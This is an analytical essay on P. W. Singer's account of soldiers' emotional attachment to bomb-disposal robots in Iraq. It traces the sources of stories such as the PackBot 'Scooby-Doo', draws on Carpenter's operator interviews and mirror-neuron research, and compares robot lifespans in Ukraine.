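# P. W. Singer on soldiers' emotional bonds with battlefield robots

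## Singer, his book and the bomb-disposal robots of Iraq

The American defence analyst P. W. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, described how robots entered the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and asked how they would change fighting. He noticed that soldiers grew fond of them, especially the small tracked machines that bomb-disposal teams sent up to roadside bombs. In Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* (May 2009), Singer said that such systems "aren't designed to promote intimacy", yet soldiers were forming bonds with them.

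### The author and the book

Peter Warren Singer was then 34 and the youngest person ever to be a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He had a doctorate in government from Harvard and had coordinated the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. His two earlier books were *Corporate Warriors*, about companies that hire out soldiers, and *Children at War*, about child soldiers. In Brookings' *Inside the Rise of the Warbots* (2009), an interviewer from Wired's Danger Room blog asked him about the switch to robots, and he answered that all three books concern who does the fighting. Earlier revolutions in war had produced weapons that shot faster or further or made a bigger bang, but he thought robots were starting to end humans' 5,000-year monopoly on fighting.

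He has stayed close to the subject since. The *Full Site Text* (2026) of his website lists him as a strategist at New America, another Washington think tank, a professor of practice at Arizona State University and a founder of Useful Fiction, a company that specialises in "strategic narrative". *Burn-In*, one of the novels he wrote with August Cole, follows an FBI agent who has to field-test a police robot and learn to work with it as a partner.

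Singer spent four years on *Wired for War*. He read two decades of American military journals and interviewed nearly everyone he could find with a stake in the subject: roboticists, science fiction writers, generals, drone pilots, human rights workers, Iraqi insurgents, and 19-year-old specialists at the bottom of the chain of command. He wanted to record a change while it was happening, and regretted that nobody had done the same for the atomic bomb. He limited himself to unclassified material and to technology already in use or at the prototype stage. On a book blog, Singer (2009) gave his question as "What happens when science fiction becomes battlefield reality?" and called the book's style a small insurgency against the staid writing in his field. A reviewer in American Scientist found his previous books readable but scholarly, and this one "caffeinated" and "technology-hyping". The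 book still sold well, and the US Navy, the US Army and the Royal Air Force put it on their professional reading lists.

The book's twenty-two chapters fall into two parts. Part one covers the machines: their history, how they work, who builds them and who refuses to. Part two covers the consequences, from tactics and terrorism to the laws of war, and includes chapter fifteen, "The Psychology of Warbots", and chapter seventeen, "Changing the Experience of War and the Warrior". When Singer discussed that changed experience at the Carnegie Council in New York in February 2009, his main example was the drone pilot who spends twelve hours directing strikes from a base in Nevada and is at the dinner table with his children twenty minutes after leaving work. Bomb-disposal soldiers also worked by remote control, but they did it in Iraq, on the same road as the robot and the bomb.

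### What a bomb-disposal team does

An explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) team finds and disarms bombs. Before Iraq, according to Singer, neither the troops nor their commanders valued these teams much. They usually arrived after the fighting to clear weapons caches and unexploded ammunition. Then insurgents began using improvised explosive devices (IEDs), home-made bombs that they typically hid at the roadside and disguised as rubbish or scrap metal. Singer reports 5,607 roadside bomb attacks in the first year of the fighting. By 2006 the average was nearly 2,500 a month, more than five times the first-year rate. IEDs became the leading cause of casualties among both American troops and Iraqi civilians, and the Pentagon was soon spending more than $6.1 billion on countering them.

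The teams' workload followed. In a typical tour each one went out on more than 600 calls and defused or safely blew up about two devices a day. Insurgents were said to be offering $50,000 for the death of an EOD soldier. (In the book this is a rumoured bounty; in the Carnegie Council talk it had become a plain fact.)

On a call, the team keeps its distance and sends a ground robot ahead. A technician drives it up to the suspicious object and examines the object through the robot's zoom camera. In Singer's description, the technician then takes the bomb apart with the robot's gripper. Such delicate work was probably not most of the job. According to *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), bomb-disposal technicians use robots mainly for reconnaissance and for carrying an explosive charge to the site to detonate, and they usually steer the robot themselves for both.

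A robot lets the bomb-disposal technician stay back from the bomb. Depending on the size of the charge, Singer writes, a person may have to be fifty yards away to escape death and as much as half a mile away to escape injury. The pressure wave can break limbs even when no fragment hits.

Working with the robots also involved a lot of drudgery. Julie Carpenter, who studied EOD personnel and their robots for her dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), said in University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* that one soldier might run many stressful missions in a day and then have to clean the sand out of the robot. Some robots stopped working or fell over in the field. So the operator knew the robot from maintenance and breakdowns as well as from the moments when it stood between the team and a bomb.

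Singer opens his first chapter by describing the destruction of a PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot, as if a human soldier had died. A soldier gets close enough to an IED to see the wires, the bomb explodes, and the rest of the team finds little left to put on the helicopter. That night the team's commander, a Navy chief petty officer, writes a letter of condolence. He praises the dead soldier's bravery, apologises for being unable to change what happened, and adds a consolation: "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." Singer then reveals that the soldier was a robot and that the letter went by e-mail to its manufacturer, iRobot, in an office park outside Boston.

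The opening is effective, but most of the language that makes the robot a comrade, such as the "most fearless" member of the unit who never complained, is Singer's narration. In the one line Singer quotes from him, the chief partly undercuts this image by explaining that losing a robot is bearable because it is nobody's child. iRobot displayed the letter among the customer testimonials on its website, just below one from a Connecticut housewife who was pleased with her Roomba, the company's robot vacuum cleaner.

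### PackBot and TALON

PackBot grew out of a 1998 contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It weighed 42 pounds (19 kilograms), cost just under $150,000 and was about the size of a lawn mower. It ran on tracks and had rotating flippers that helped it climb stairs and rocks. Soldiers could swap equipment such as chemical sensors and spare batteries in and out of its eight payload bays. The EOD (bomb-disposal) version had an extendable arm with a camera "head" and a clawlike gripper. In September 2001, engineers from iRobot drove PackBots to the ruins of the World Trade Center to help with the search. Soon afterwards, American troops were sending them into caves in Afghanistan that might be booby-trapped.

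Its main competitor, TALON, came from Foster-Miller, an engineering firm twenty minutes' drive away, and went on sale in 2000. It looked like a small tank, weighed just over a hundred pounds and could keep up a jogging pace of about 5.5 miles an hour for five hours. It too had an arm and a gripper, but its main camera sat on a separate mast. Foster-Miller used snowmobile treads, while iRobot had spent nine months developing special tracks. For night vision, a soldier slipped his own goggles over the camera. The firm's executives liked to tell Singer how much damage a TALON could survive. After an explosion threw one off a bridge and into a river, the soldiers found its damaged control unit and drove the robot out of the water.

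Singer describes the operator's controls most fully for SWORDS, a TALON with a gun mount in place of the gripping arm. They came in a suitcase of about thirty pounds containing a video screen, a handful of buttons and two joysticks. Five cameras fed the screen, including one for driving forwards and one for reversing. The bomb-disposal robots had different cameras and tools, but a soldier still watched a screen and steered by hand. Both companies were borrowing from video games to make this easier. When Singer visited iRobot, employees were driving a tracked robot down the hallway with an Xbox controller.

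The robots therefore had little autonomy, meaning the ability to choose their own actions without a person steering them. PackBot could drive itself, and could even retrace its path to its starting point, but soldiers typically ran it by remote control. It originally came with so much artificial intelligence software that the army asked iRobot to remove some of the programs and make the robot, in Singer's word, "dumber". SWORDS had very little intelligence of its own. Its operator drove it and fired its weapons, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unspooled behind it.

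The PackBot in the chief's letter "always" went first because somebody with a controller sent it first. If soldiers credited such a machine with courage, they were crediting it with decisions that a member of their own team had made. Their bonds with these robots therefore did not come from the robots behaving like independent agents.

### How many there were

Singer writes that the force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no robots on the ground, but that there were 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 5,000 by the end of 2006. He gives 12,000 as a projection for the end of 2008, and the same wording appears in *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from the book in Wilson Quarterly. Speaking later at the Carnegie Council, he presented the projected figure as current: "We now have 12,000 on the ground." It may well have been right by then, but readers quoting it may need to note that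 it was originally a forecast.

The 12,000 figure also covers far more than bomb-disposal robots. About 22 kinds of ground robot were operating in Iraq by 2008. One of the most common was MARCBOT, a $5,000 machine resembling a toy truck with a camera on a stick. Soldiers used it to look under cars, and most could learn to drive it in under an hour. Nearly 2,000 of the robots in the field were TALONs. The figure shows how ordinary it had become for soldiers to work near robots, but it doesn't show how many of the robots were used for bomb disposal or how many soldiers felt anything for one.

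In 2008 iRobot won a Pentagon contract worth $286 million for up to 3,000 more machines, and Foster-Miller had one worth $400 million for another 2,000 TALONs. Foster-Miller was building fifty to sixty TALONs a month and repairing about a hundred, and it ran what people called a "robot hospital" in Baghdad. One TALON went through the company's Massachusetts workshop after three separate explosions and got new arms and cameras each time. Since blown-up robots could often be repaired, a soldier could reasonably ask for his own machine back, as did the one who wanted "Scooby-Doo" fixed and would not be consoled with a new robot.

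Singer describes signs of fondness for the robots in his opening chapter, well before he discusses psychology. Touring Foster-Miller in the autumn of 2006, he saw scorched paper stuck to a TALON that had come back from the war. Edward Godere, a vice president of the firm, explained that soldiers had started taping Playboy centrefolds to the robots, and compared the practice to the pin-up art on bombers in the Second World War. Thank-you letters from the field covered the walls at both companies. "This little guy saved our butts on many occasions," one EOD soldier wrote. Troops liked the first PackBots sent to Afghanistan for testing so much that they would not let iRobot take them back.

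The letters express real gratitude, though the companies that displayed them on their walls were selling robots. None of this quite amounts to attachment in the strict sense, a bond with one particular machine that an identical one could not replace. Bomber crews decorated their aircraft too, and troops who keep a useful prototype may just want a robot, in which case any PackBot would do.

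## The stories Singer told and where they came from

Singer's best evidence for attachment in the strict sense is the story of a PackBot called Scooby-Doo. The story was about three years old when he told it in 2009, and both the robot's manufacturer and the man who ran the repair shop had told it before him.

### Scooby-Doo

A bomb-disposal team in Iraq had a robot called Scooby-Doo and kept a tally of its successful jobs on its head. In 2005 a bomb blew the robot apart. A technician from the team carried the remains to the military's robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad, and asked the staff to fix it. They couldn't, and although he could have had a new robot, he wanted Scooby-Doo back.

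Replacing a wrecked robot was routine. According to StrategyPage's *The Four Hour Robot Repair Guarantee* (2005), troops that year could take a broken robot, or just its remains, to the army's shop in Baghdad and get a working replacement if the staff could not fix it within four hours. The technician was turning down such a replacement, and he would have had little reason to be upset if he had only cared about having a PackBot.

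Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, told the story at a technology conference in San Diego in May 2006. The NZ Herald was among the papers that ran the Reuters report. In Angle's version, the soldiers grieved when the robot blew up after 35 successful missions, and one told the repair technicians, "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life." Angle thought the bond "very rational". He said the soldiers had lost "a contributing member of the team", which was not like losing a helmet or a machine gun. Engadget's *Soldiers bond with bots on battlefield* (2006) repeated the story that month, but in its version the operator made his plea to iRobot itself.

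A year later, Joel Garreau of the Washington Post published an eyewitness account from Ted Bogosh, a Marine master sergeant who had run the shop at Camp Victory. (The military electronics association AFCEA separately lists him as manager of the joint robotics repair facility at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama.) Kelly Hills quotes the passage in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, a blog post about the article. Bogosh remembered the technician coming in with a small box. The biggest piece inside was the robot's head, about three inches by three by four, with the camera in it and "its battle list, its track record" painted on the side. "This had been a really great robot," Bogosh said.

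When Singer told the story to Live Science in 2009, he did not mention Bogosh or Camp Victory. Garreau had described the technician as visibly upset, but in Singer's version the technician had tears in his eyes. Singer may have heard that detail from someone he interviewed, or it may have been added as the story was retold.

Singer was fond of the story himself, and named his family's Roomba Scooby Doo 2 after a PackBot that "carried out 17 missions in Iraq" before enemy fire destroyed it. In an online discussion of his book, The WELL's *P.W. Singer, Wired For War* (2009), he posted part of a chapter he had cut, about his cat's repeated fights with the Roomba. Another participant remembered the picture of the PackBot and its scorecard, and wrote that he had felt sorry for the robot too.

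That makes 17 missions against Angle's 35, and later writers give 19. The robot's painted head went on display in iRobot's museum with a plaque. According to Gizmodo's *The Sad Story of a Real Life R2-D2*, the inscription lists 17 IEDs, one car bomb and one unexploded bomb, for a total of 19. Singer's 17 is probably just the IEDs. eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive* (2012) reports that the robot was destroyed on its 19th mission, but it would have been the 20th if all 19 jobs on the tally had succeeded. Angle's 35 doesn't match the tally. He may have been counting every trip, including those on which the team found nothing to disarm, but Reuters reported 35 *successful* missions. The tally is better evidence than Angle's memory because the team painted it as it went along.

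Accounts also differ on where the remains went. In eWeek's version, the owner shipped the pieces to the United States, hoping to get them repaired. He may have tried the manufacturer after the shop in Iraq turned him away, which would explain how the head ended up at iRobot.

The two earliest tellers, Angle and Bogosh, differ on a point that matters more than the confusion over numbers. They agree on the name, the explosion and the plea for a repair, but only Bogosh says the technician refused a new robot. That refusal makes this a story about attachment to one machine, and the only evidence for it is Bogosh's memory, though he was a first-hand witness and had nothing to sell.

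### The letter to its mother

The chief petty officer's message about his destroyed robot also changed as Singer retold it. In the book, Singer names iRobot as the recipient. At the Carnegie Council in February 2009, he said the commander wrote "a letter back to the United States" but did not say who received it. In the Wilson Quarterly version, Singer uses "at least" in his own words to introduce the line about the robot's mother, but in the talk he read the phrase as part of the chief's message.

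Leaving out the recipient changes how the story sounds. A listener in New York would naturally have pictured a grieving commander writing to somebody's family, or at least writing privately. In the book, the commander is a customer telling a supplier that its product was destroyed doing its job, and the supplier liked the message enough to publish it.

The chief was joking. His line is funny and comforting only if writer and reader both know that a robot is not a person. Before Singer's book came out, the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons quoted a similar line from Colonel Bruce Jette, who helped bring new robots to the troops: "I'm sorry your robot died, can we get another?" Jette, too, imagined writing to iRobot, but unlike Scooby-Doo's technician, he would happily have taken a replacement.

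Major John Amiss, the Marine then commanding the repair detachment, put it more bluntly in the U.S. Army's *Robot repair shop helps keep troops safe*. Mentioning a TALON that had blown up the week before, he said, "We can lose a million of them and it's worth it." Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who reviewed Singer's book for American Scientist (2009), similarly read the chief's line as relief, and placed it alongside a Pentagon official's praise for machines that feel no hunger or fear.

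Gusterson seems right about the line itself. The chief may also have been sad, since people joke about things that upset them. But anyone who quotes him as proof that soldiers confused robots with comrades reverses the meaning of the story.

### Promotions, medals and funerals

Singer also told Live Science that several teams had promoted their robots or awarded them Purple Hearts, the American decoration for troops wounded or killed by the enemy, and that there had been a military funeral. The article names no units.

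Strange Horizons, drawing on the Washington Post's 2007 reporting, identifies one of the promoted robots as a TALON belonging to the 737th Ordnance Company. Its soldiers made it a staff sergeant, and "Sgt. TALON" had three Purple Hearts. Presumably it had been blown up and repaired three times, and the soldiers were applying the rule for wounded humans literally. The Post had also reported that troops were nominating several bomb-clearing robots for medals. Its 2007 reporting is therefore the source of both the fullest version of the Scooby-Doo story and the best-documented promotion.

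Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (November 2007), which also appeared before Singer's book, described soldiers giving their scout robots names, honorary "promotions" and "Purple Hearts". The magazine's quotation marks around both honours seem right, since these were unofficial awards that units gave their own robots, half in fun.

The funeral story is harder to trace. Singer doesn't name the robot, the place or the unit. Most people who have heard of a robot funeral are thinking of a different story, about a MARCBOT called Boomer that soldiers buried at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad. That story surfaced in 2013, four years after *Wired for War*. Singer could have heard of the same burial another way, but nothing connects the two accounts.

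The Boomer story seems to have started with a comment on Reddit. In 2013 the press picked up Julie Carpenter's interviews with 23 bomb-disposal personnel, and soldiers online began swapping their own stories. Audra Schroeder quoted one soldier in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*. He wrote that some infantrymen he had worked with lost a MARCBOT, awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, and gave it a full burial with a 21-gun salute. "Some people got upset about it," he added, "but those little bastards can develop a personality". He did not say he was there or give a date, and the robot has no name in the comment as Schroeder quotes it.

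Nine years later the anthropologist Roberto González (2022), in *Requiem for a War Robot*, told the story with an open grave, a bugler playing "Taps" and troops sweating in 114-degree heat. He calls the robot Boomer, dates its medals to 2013 and quotes the same remark about little bastards with personalities. The date can hardly be right, because American combat units had left Iraq at the end of 2011. It seems to be the year of the Reddit thread instead.

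Funeralwise's *Do Robots Deserve Funerals?* repeats the mistake of dating the burial to 2013. It also passes on another website's complaint that the thousands of Iraqi civilians who died "the same year as Boomer" received no such honours. One could make that complaint about any year of the war, but 2013 is the wrong year for Boomer.

Harper's has better, though much less vivid, evidence for robot funerals than the Boomer story. It quotes a researcher who had interviewed members of a bomb-disposal team. They would describe a disabled robot as an important tool, then add "poor little guy", or say that "they had a funeral for it". This evidence is better because the team members were at least telling an interviewer about their own unit.

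### Anecdotes as data

Singer expected readers to object to his reliance on stories. In his author's note, he compares his approach to that of ethnographers, who collect individual accounts to find wider patterns: "one story may be an anecdote, but a collection of them is data." He also says he uses stories because people absorb new ideas most easily through them.

The comparison with ethnography is partly fair. If many soldiers who have never met describe doing the same odd thing, they are probably doing it. But an ethnographer normally spends a long time with one group and sees the dull days as well as the striking ones, whereas many of the robot stories reached Singer after a company or a reporter had picked them out because they were striking. Twenty such stories can show that something happens, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often.

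The companies had commercial reasons to tell these stories. When Angle told the Scooby-Doo story, iRobot had been on the stock market for about six months and had just won a $26 million navy order for 213 more PackBots. According to the NZ Herald, he also had in mind a civilian machine that would inspire similar feelings, and he thought such robots would one day help care for children and the elderly. Singer reports that iRobot later ran a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign called "I Love Robots", and that Foster-Miller's promotional material quoted a marine's e-mail praising his unit's TALON. The Gizmodo article on Scooby-Doo, part of a series about iRobot's machines, ends by thanking four of the company's employees. These commercial interests don't make the stories false, but the companies had little reason to publicize soldiers who replaced a lost robot without minding.

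Plenty of operators must have handed over a wreck, taken the replacement and gone back to work, though nobody seems to have counted them. Angle said in 2006 that the robots in Iraq were going out on 600 to 700 missions a day, which comes to more than 200,000 a year. According to StrategyPage, the Baghdad repair shop was averaging about 50 repairs a week by September 2005, or some 2,500 a year. Scooby-Doo's visit is the one that everybody retells.

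Retelling also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Oklahoma Gazette wrote that Singer "had seen" soldiers grow this attached, but in the Live Science article it cited, he only recounts what others did. González quotes a Marine whose "obnoxious" robot kept "driving itself into a ditch right next to a suspected IED". Schroeder had quoted exactly those words from a Reddit user in 2013. The two are presumably the same man, so treating the quotations as separate accounts would count one robot twice.

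The stories also contain humour that outsiders can easily miss. The soldier who reported the burial at Taji had also worked with a PackBot called Danny DeVito. His team once sent it to rescue a stranded TALON, which they named Owen Wilson because the actor had recently attempted suicide. The choice of name does not seem very tender. Other Reddit users thought naming a robot was no different from naming a gun, a truck or a ship. A 21-gun salute for something that looks like a toy truck is also funny, but the soldiers may still have meant it. Some people at Taji evidently took it seriously enough to find it offensive.

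In American Scientist, Gusterson called the book "largely an insider's critique" and thought Singer would have had more distance if he had talked to more critics outside the military and the robotics business. His examples of Singer's credulity were a heat-ray weapon and the Predator drone, but he repeated the stories of soldiers' attachment to robots, including the one about a soldier who ran through gunfire for a PackBot, without questioning them.

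Singer was probably right not to dismiss these stories. Even without the company testimonials, there are accounts from Bogosh, who saw the technician and the painted head, from Carpenter's interviewees, and from soldiers on Reddit who were not selling anything and who disagreed with one another. A Marine also told González a second-hand story ("Story has it", he said) about a robot nicknamed "Johnny 5" that a team tattooed with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each member supposedly took home a tattooed piece. These people served in different units, worked with different machines and spoke in very different tones, so they are unlikely to have all been copying Angle's conference talk.

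This evidence is enough to establish that soldiers commonly named their robots and that more than one unit gave its robot mock honours. There is much less evidence that soldiers grieved for a particular robot so much that they would not accept a new one in its place. That evidence consists of one good case, Scooby-Doo, and a few hints.

The hostile stories support Singer in a way he might not have expected. The Marine with the obnoxious robot told González that his team eventually drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose and "blew the stupid bastard to pieces". The team was plainly not fond of the robot, but the Marine also complained that it would "steer whichever way it wanted", as though a faulty remote-controlled machine were choosing to annoy him.

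## Why soldiers grew attached to robots

In the Live Science interview where he told the Scooby-Doo story, Singer also explained the technician's tears. "It sounds silly," he said, but the man had been through battle, "the most psychologically searing experience", and the robot had saved him "time and time again". The article also paraphrases Singer as saying that a system of mirror neurons becomes active when a person watches someone or something move. This system helps people understand another being's state of mind, but it can also lead them to project personalities and emotions onto objects.

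The explanation has two parts, and either can apply without the other. The first is the soldier's own experience of battle and rescue, which might leave him grateful to a robot even if he didn't imagine that it had a character. The second is the mirror-neuron argument, which would apply to anybody watching a machine move, so a bystander might pity a robot that had never done anything for him.

### Mirror neurons

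A mirror neuron is a brain cell that fires both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma found such cells in macaque monkeys, in a part of the brain that plans movement. They suggested that the monkeys understood what others were doing by matching it to their own movements. Other researchers soon extended the idea to human empathy, speech and autism, and it was still very popular when Singer gave his interview.

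Neuroscientists have since become more cautious about mirror neurons. Heyes and Catmur reviewed a decade of later work in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* and concluded that mirror-neuron brain areas help with low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with working out what somebody intends. Crediting a robot with courage or stubbornness is a judgement about its intentions, so this conclusion casts some doubt on Singer's explanation.

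The link with empathy has held up a little better. *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, published in April 2026, describes a brain-scan experiment in which people listened to the sounds of hand and mouth actions. Those whose mirror systems responded more strongly also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire, and these differences in response accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. The correlation is substantial, but it does not show that mirror activity produces empathy.

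An early brain-scan study concluded that the human premotor cortex mirrors "only" biological actions. *The anthropomorphic brain* (Gazzola, Rizzolatti and colleagues, 2007) contradicted this, finding no difference between watching a human hand and watching a robotic one do simple things like grasping a cup.

Cross, Liepelt and colleagues (2011), in *Robotic movement preferentially engages the action observation network*, separated the effect of how a thing moves from the effect of how it looks. They showed 22 people silent clips of a professional break-dancer dancing either naturally or like a robot. A second group of 23 also watched a Lego figure animated frame by frame to copy the same dances. The brain regions that respond to other people's actions, some of which are thought to contain mirror neurons, responded more strongly to stiff, robotic movement than to natural movement, whether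 the dancer was the man or the toy.

Singer was therefore right that a moving machine can engage this system. But a stronger response probably doesn't mean more empathy. If it did, the viewers would have felt more for the man when he moved jerkily like a robot than when he danced normally, which seems unlikely. Cross and her colleagues thought the network was also responding to unfamiliar movement. That response should presumably fade as an operator drives the same robot every day, but soldiers said their affection grew.

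A PackBot also differs greatly from a Lego dancer. According to the review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, people found it harder to make a movement while watching a human partner make a conflicting one. A humanlike robot had the same effect, but an industrial robot arm did not. A bomb-disposal robot is more or less an industrial arm on tracks, and its operator spends much of a mission watching its camera feed and sees little of the robot itself.

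Soldiers plainly do project personalities onto robots, but mirror neurons don't explain this very well, and Singer's account is nearly as strong without them.

### The colonel and the mine-clearing robot

Joel Garreau's Washington Post article also described a test of a mine-clearing robot built by the roboticist Mark Tilden. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reproduces the passage. The robot walked through a minefield on several legs. Each time it found a mine, it blew it up, lost a leg, then got up and continued on the legs it had left. Tilden was delighted when it was still pulling itself forward on its last leg, but the army colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it "inhumane".

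The colonel was watching a test, so the robot had presumably never saved his life, and the passage mentions no other history between them. If the story is accurate, seeing a damaged robot keep moving can be enough to upset an experienced officer, even without the battle and rescue in Singer's explanation.

Experiments on how people react to robots in "pain" fit this case better than the mirror-neuron studies. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of either kind of hand. An earlier part was larger only for human pain, but the difference between human and robot fell just short of statistical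 significance. The study was small, and the robot hands were humanlike. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier research had used a limited range of pictures, and tested 39 adults with a more varied set of human and robot faces, though Tilden's machine probably resembled a face even less than a hand.

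The colonel felt pity, which is different from attachment. Nothing in the story suggests that he wanted that particular robot afterwards, or that he would have minded less if Tilden had swapped in an identical one halfway across the field. The case shows how easily people feel sorry for a machine. Explaining why the technician wouldn't accept a replacement for Scooby-Doo requires looking at what happens between an operator and a robot over weeks and months.

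### Carpenter's interviews

Julie Carpenter asked operators about this for her University of Washington dissertation. In 2011 she interviewed 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen had served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marines. She advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn and put up flyers in veterans' hospitals and coffee shops near bases, but she found most participants through other participants. She had not planned to study only explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) personnel, but her first contact came from that community, and so did the rest.

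Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then talked with Carpenter for about forty minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. She asked how they and the robot divided up the work, what story about robots stuck in their minds, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with the longest. She also asked "what is a robot?" at the beginning and again at the end. Participants volunteered and recommended their friends, so they were not a random sample, and the interviews can't be used to estimate what share of operators feel attached to their robots. Carpenter did not watch anybody at work, so her evidence is limited to how operators talk about robots.

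On the questionnaire, all 23 called a robot a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Several dismissed the idea of emotional attachment. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," said Rashad, an Army staff sergeant. (Carpenter changed the names of the people and robots.) Aaron, also in the Army, said that if his team felt anything for the robot it was "anger and frustration", because it kept losing its radio link and sometimes started spinning in circles.

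Others spoke of the same sort of robot with affection. Brady's team called its TALON Elly, and he coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a bomb apart. Wade said he took care of his robot, Fido, as well as he did his team members. Jed, a Navy senior chief, said he was angry that somebody had blown up his robot, because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck" himself. He felt a little melancholy about the "poor little fella" that had "given its life", and then happy that it had been the robot and not the team.

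Carpenter is the source of more of the public discussion than is obvious. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) credits her with the "poor little guy" remark that Harper's printed without her name. She calls such mixed talk the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators know that the robot is a mechanical tool, yet at times they treat it as a pet, a person or an extension of themselves. She returned to the subject in a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces*, and ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016) carried an interview about it.

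### Why a tool can be a "poor little guy"

The two ways of talking are compatible in Jed's account, where the affection comes from the robot's job as a tool. He valued it because it could be blown up in his place. Wade gave the same reason for keeping Fido clean, charged and safely stowed, saying that if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Both accounts strongly support the part of Singer's explanation that concerns rescue. The soldiers could be grateful for the robot without mistaking it for a comrade.

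The operators were usually joking, too. Ben told Carpenter about a friend whose robot had been destroyed by an IED. The next day a sign appeared outside with the friend's name on it and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Ben said there was a real sense of loss, though nowhere near as great as when a friend is wounded. Carpenter compares such behaviour with the findings of the researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who saw computer users respond socially to machines while knowing that machines do not warrant it. Nass and Moon thought people did this without noticing, whereas Carpenter's operators mostly did notice.

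Carpenter's interviews also suggest that the personality soldiers see in a robot may partly be its operator's, rather than only something they project onto it. A cautious technician, for example, might drive a robot cautiously. Simon, a Marine, said half-humorously that you could tell the operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. David, in the Army, called the robot "an extension of my hands". The operator's influence would explain why a machine with almost no autonomy can seem to have a personality, and why remote control didn't prevent the bond. She cites an experiment suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into robots that don't look human.

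Familiarity was another reason. Brady said he wouldn't really miss a specific robot, since his unit had spares, but each one had its quirks and its controls might be looser or tighter. After four months with one, losing it meant having "to learn a whole new robot". This gave operators a practical reason to refuse a supposedly identical replacement, since it wouldn't handle in quite the same way. Scooby-Doo's technician may have had this reason among others, though it alone would be unlikely to make anyone cry.

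Carpenter found that operators were more likely to name a robot the longer they had worked with it. Naming also depended on the team. Jed remembered a young team full of pranksters who named some of their robots, and an older one where it "just kind of never came up". Connor's team named every robot it had. Late in their tour they were sleeping in the truck five or six nights a week with the TALON in the aisle, and the youngest soldier called it Danielle so he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". When Danielle was blown up, they replaced her and voted on names taken from film stars and musicians. Loneliness and boredom seem to have mattered as much here as the experience of battle. The team clearly liked having a named robot, but it could carry on with a new robot and a new name, so naming is weak evidence of attachment to one machine.

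The operators said none of this changed what they did. Carpenter asked about times when a robot was in immediate danger, and reports that the danger did not affect their decisions. Brady's answer began "yes and no", but he was clear that he would send the robot to pull on something suspicious before he sent a person. They were describing their own professionalism to a stranger, and few would admit to having put a colleague at risk to spare a machine. Still, their answers are very different from what the public was told about the research. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013), a university press release by Doree Armstrong, quotes Carpenter as saying that if you feel attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making". She was wondering about future robots that would look more like people or animals. PBS NewsHour presented an effect on battlefield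 outcomes as her conclusion, and Harper's described soldiers as "growing too attached", but her interviews don't establish either claim.

### Ukraine, where robots do not last

Aaron's frustration suggests that bonds fail to form when the robot doesn't work properly. The war in Ukraine may offer another condition that prevents them. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Most of them deliver supplies or bring back the wounded.

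The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a visit to NC13, a Ukrainian unit that uses ground robots in assaults. It opens with a quotation about machines that need neither food nor water: "we don't need to feel for them. It's a hunk of iron". Rashad said much the same about American robots, as did the Marine officer who would happily have lost a million of them. These remarks seem at odds with the story of Scooby-Doo, but soldiers who call robots expendable in general may still be fond of the one they drive, as Jed was.

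The more telling difference is that robots in Ukraine survive far fewer missions than those in Iraq did. A robot commander in the Ukrainian formation Khartia said that machines near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, and blamed mines and small attack drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). American operators in Iraq could keep a robot for months. Comparing iRobot's count of missions in Iraq with the Baghdad shop's repairs gives roughly one repair for every ninety missions, and many of the repaired robots went back to work. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different years and other workshops may have done repairs too, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

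Ukraine's August total works out at about 810 missions a day, not far above iRobot's 600 to 700 for Iraq, though some Ukrainian missions are far longer. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes a mission near Pokrovsk in which a robot took twelve hours to fetch a casualty from about twelve kilometres away.

If soldiers need time to grow attached to a robot, they won't grow very attached to one that is gone after its fourth trip. This hypothesis is reasonable, and Carpenter's finding about naming supports it, but nobody has shown that it is true of Ukraine. Connor's team would be a counterexample, at least for naming. Scooby-Doo also fits the hypothesis poorly, since its tally was only 19 jobs, not many more than Khartia's robots used to complete, though the tally may leave out some trips.

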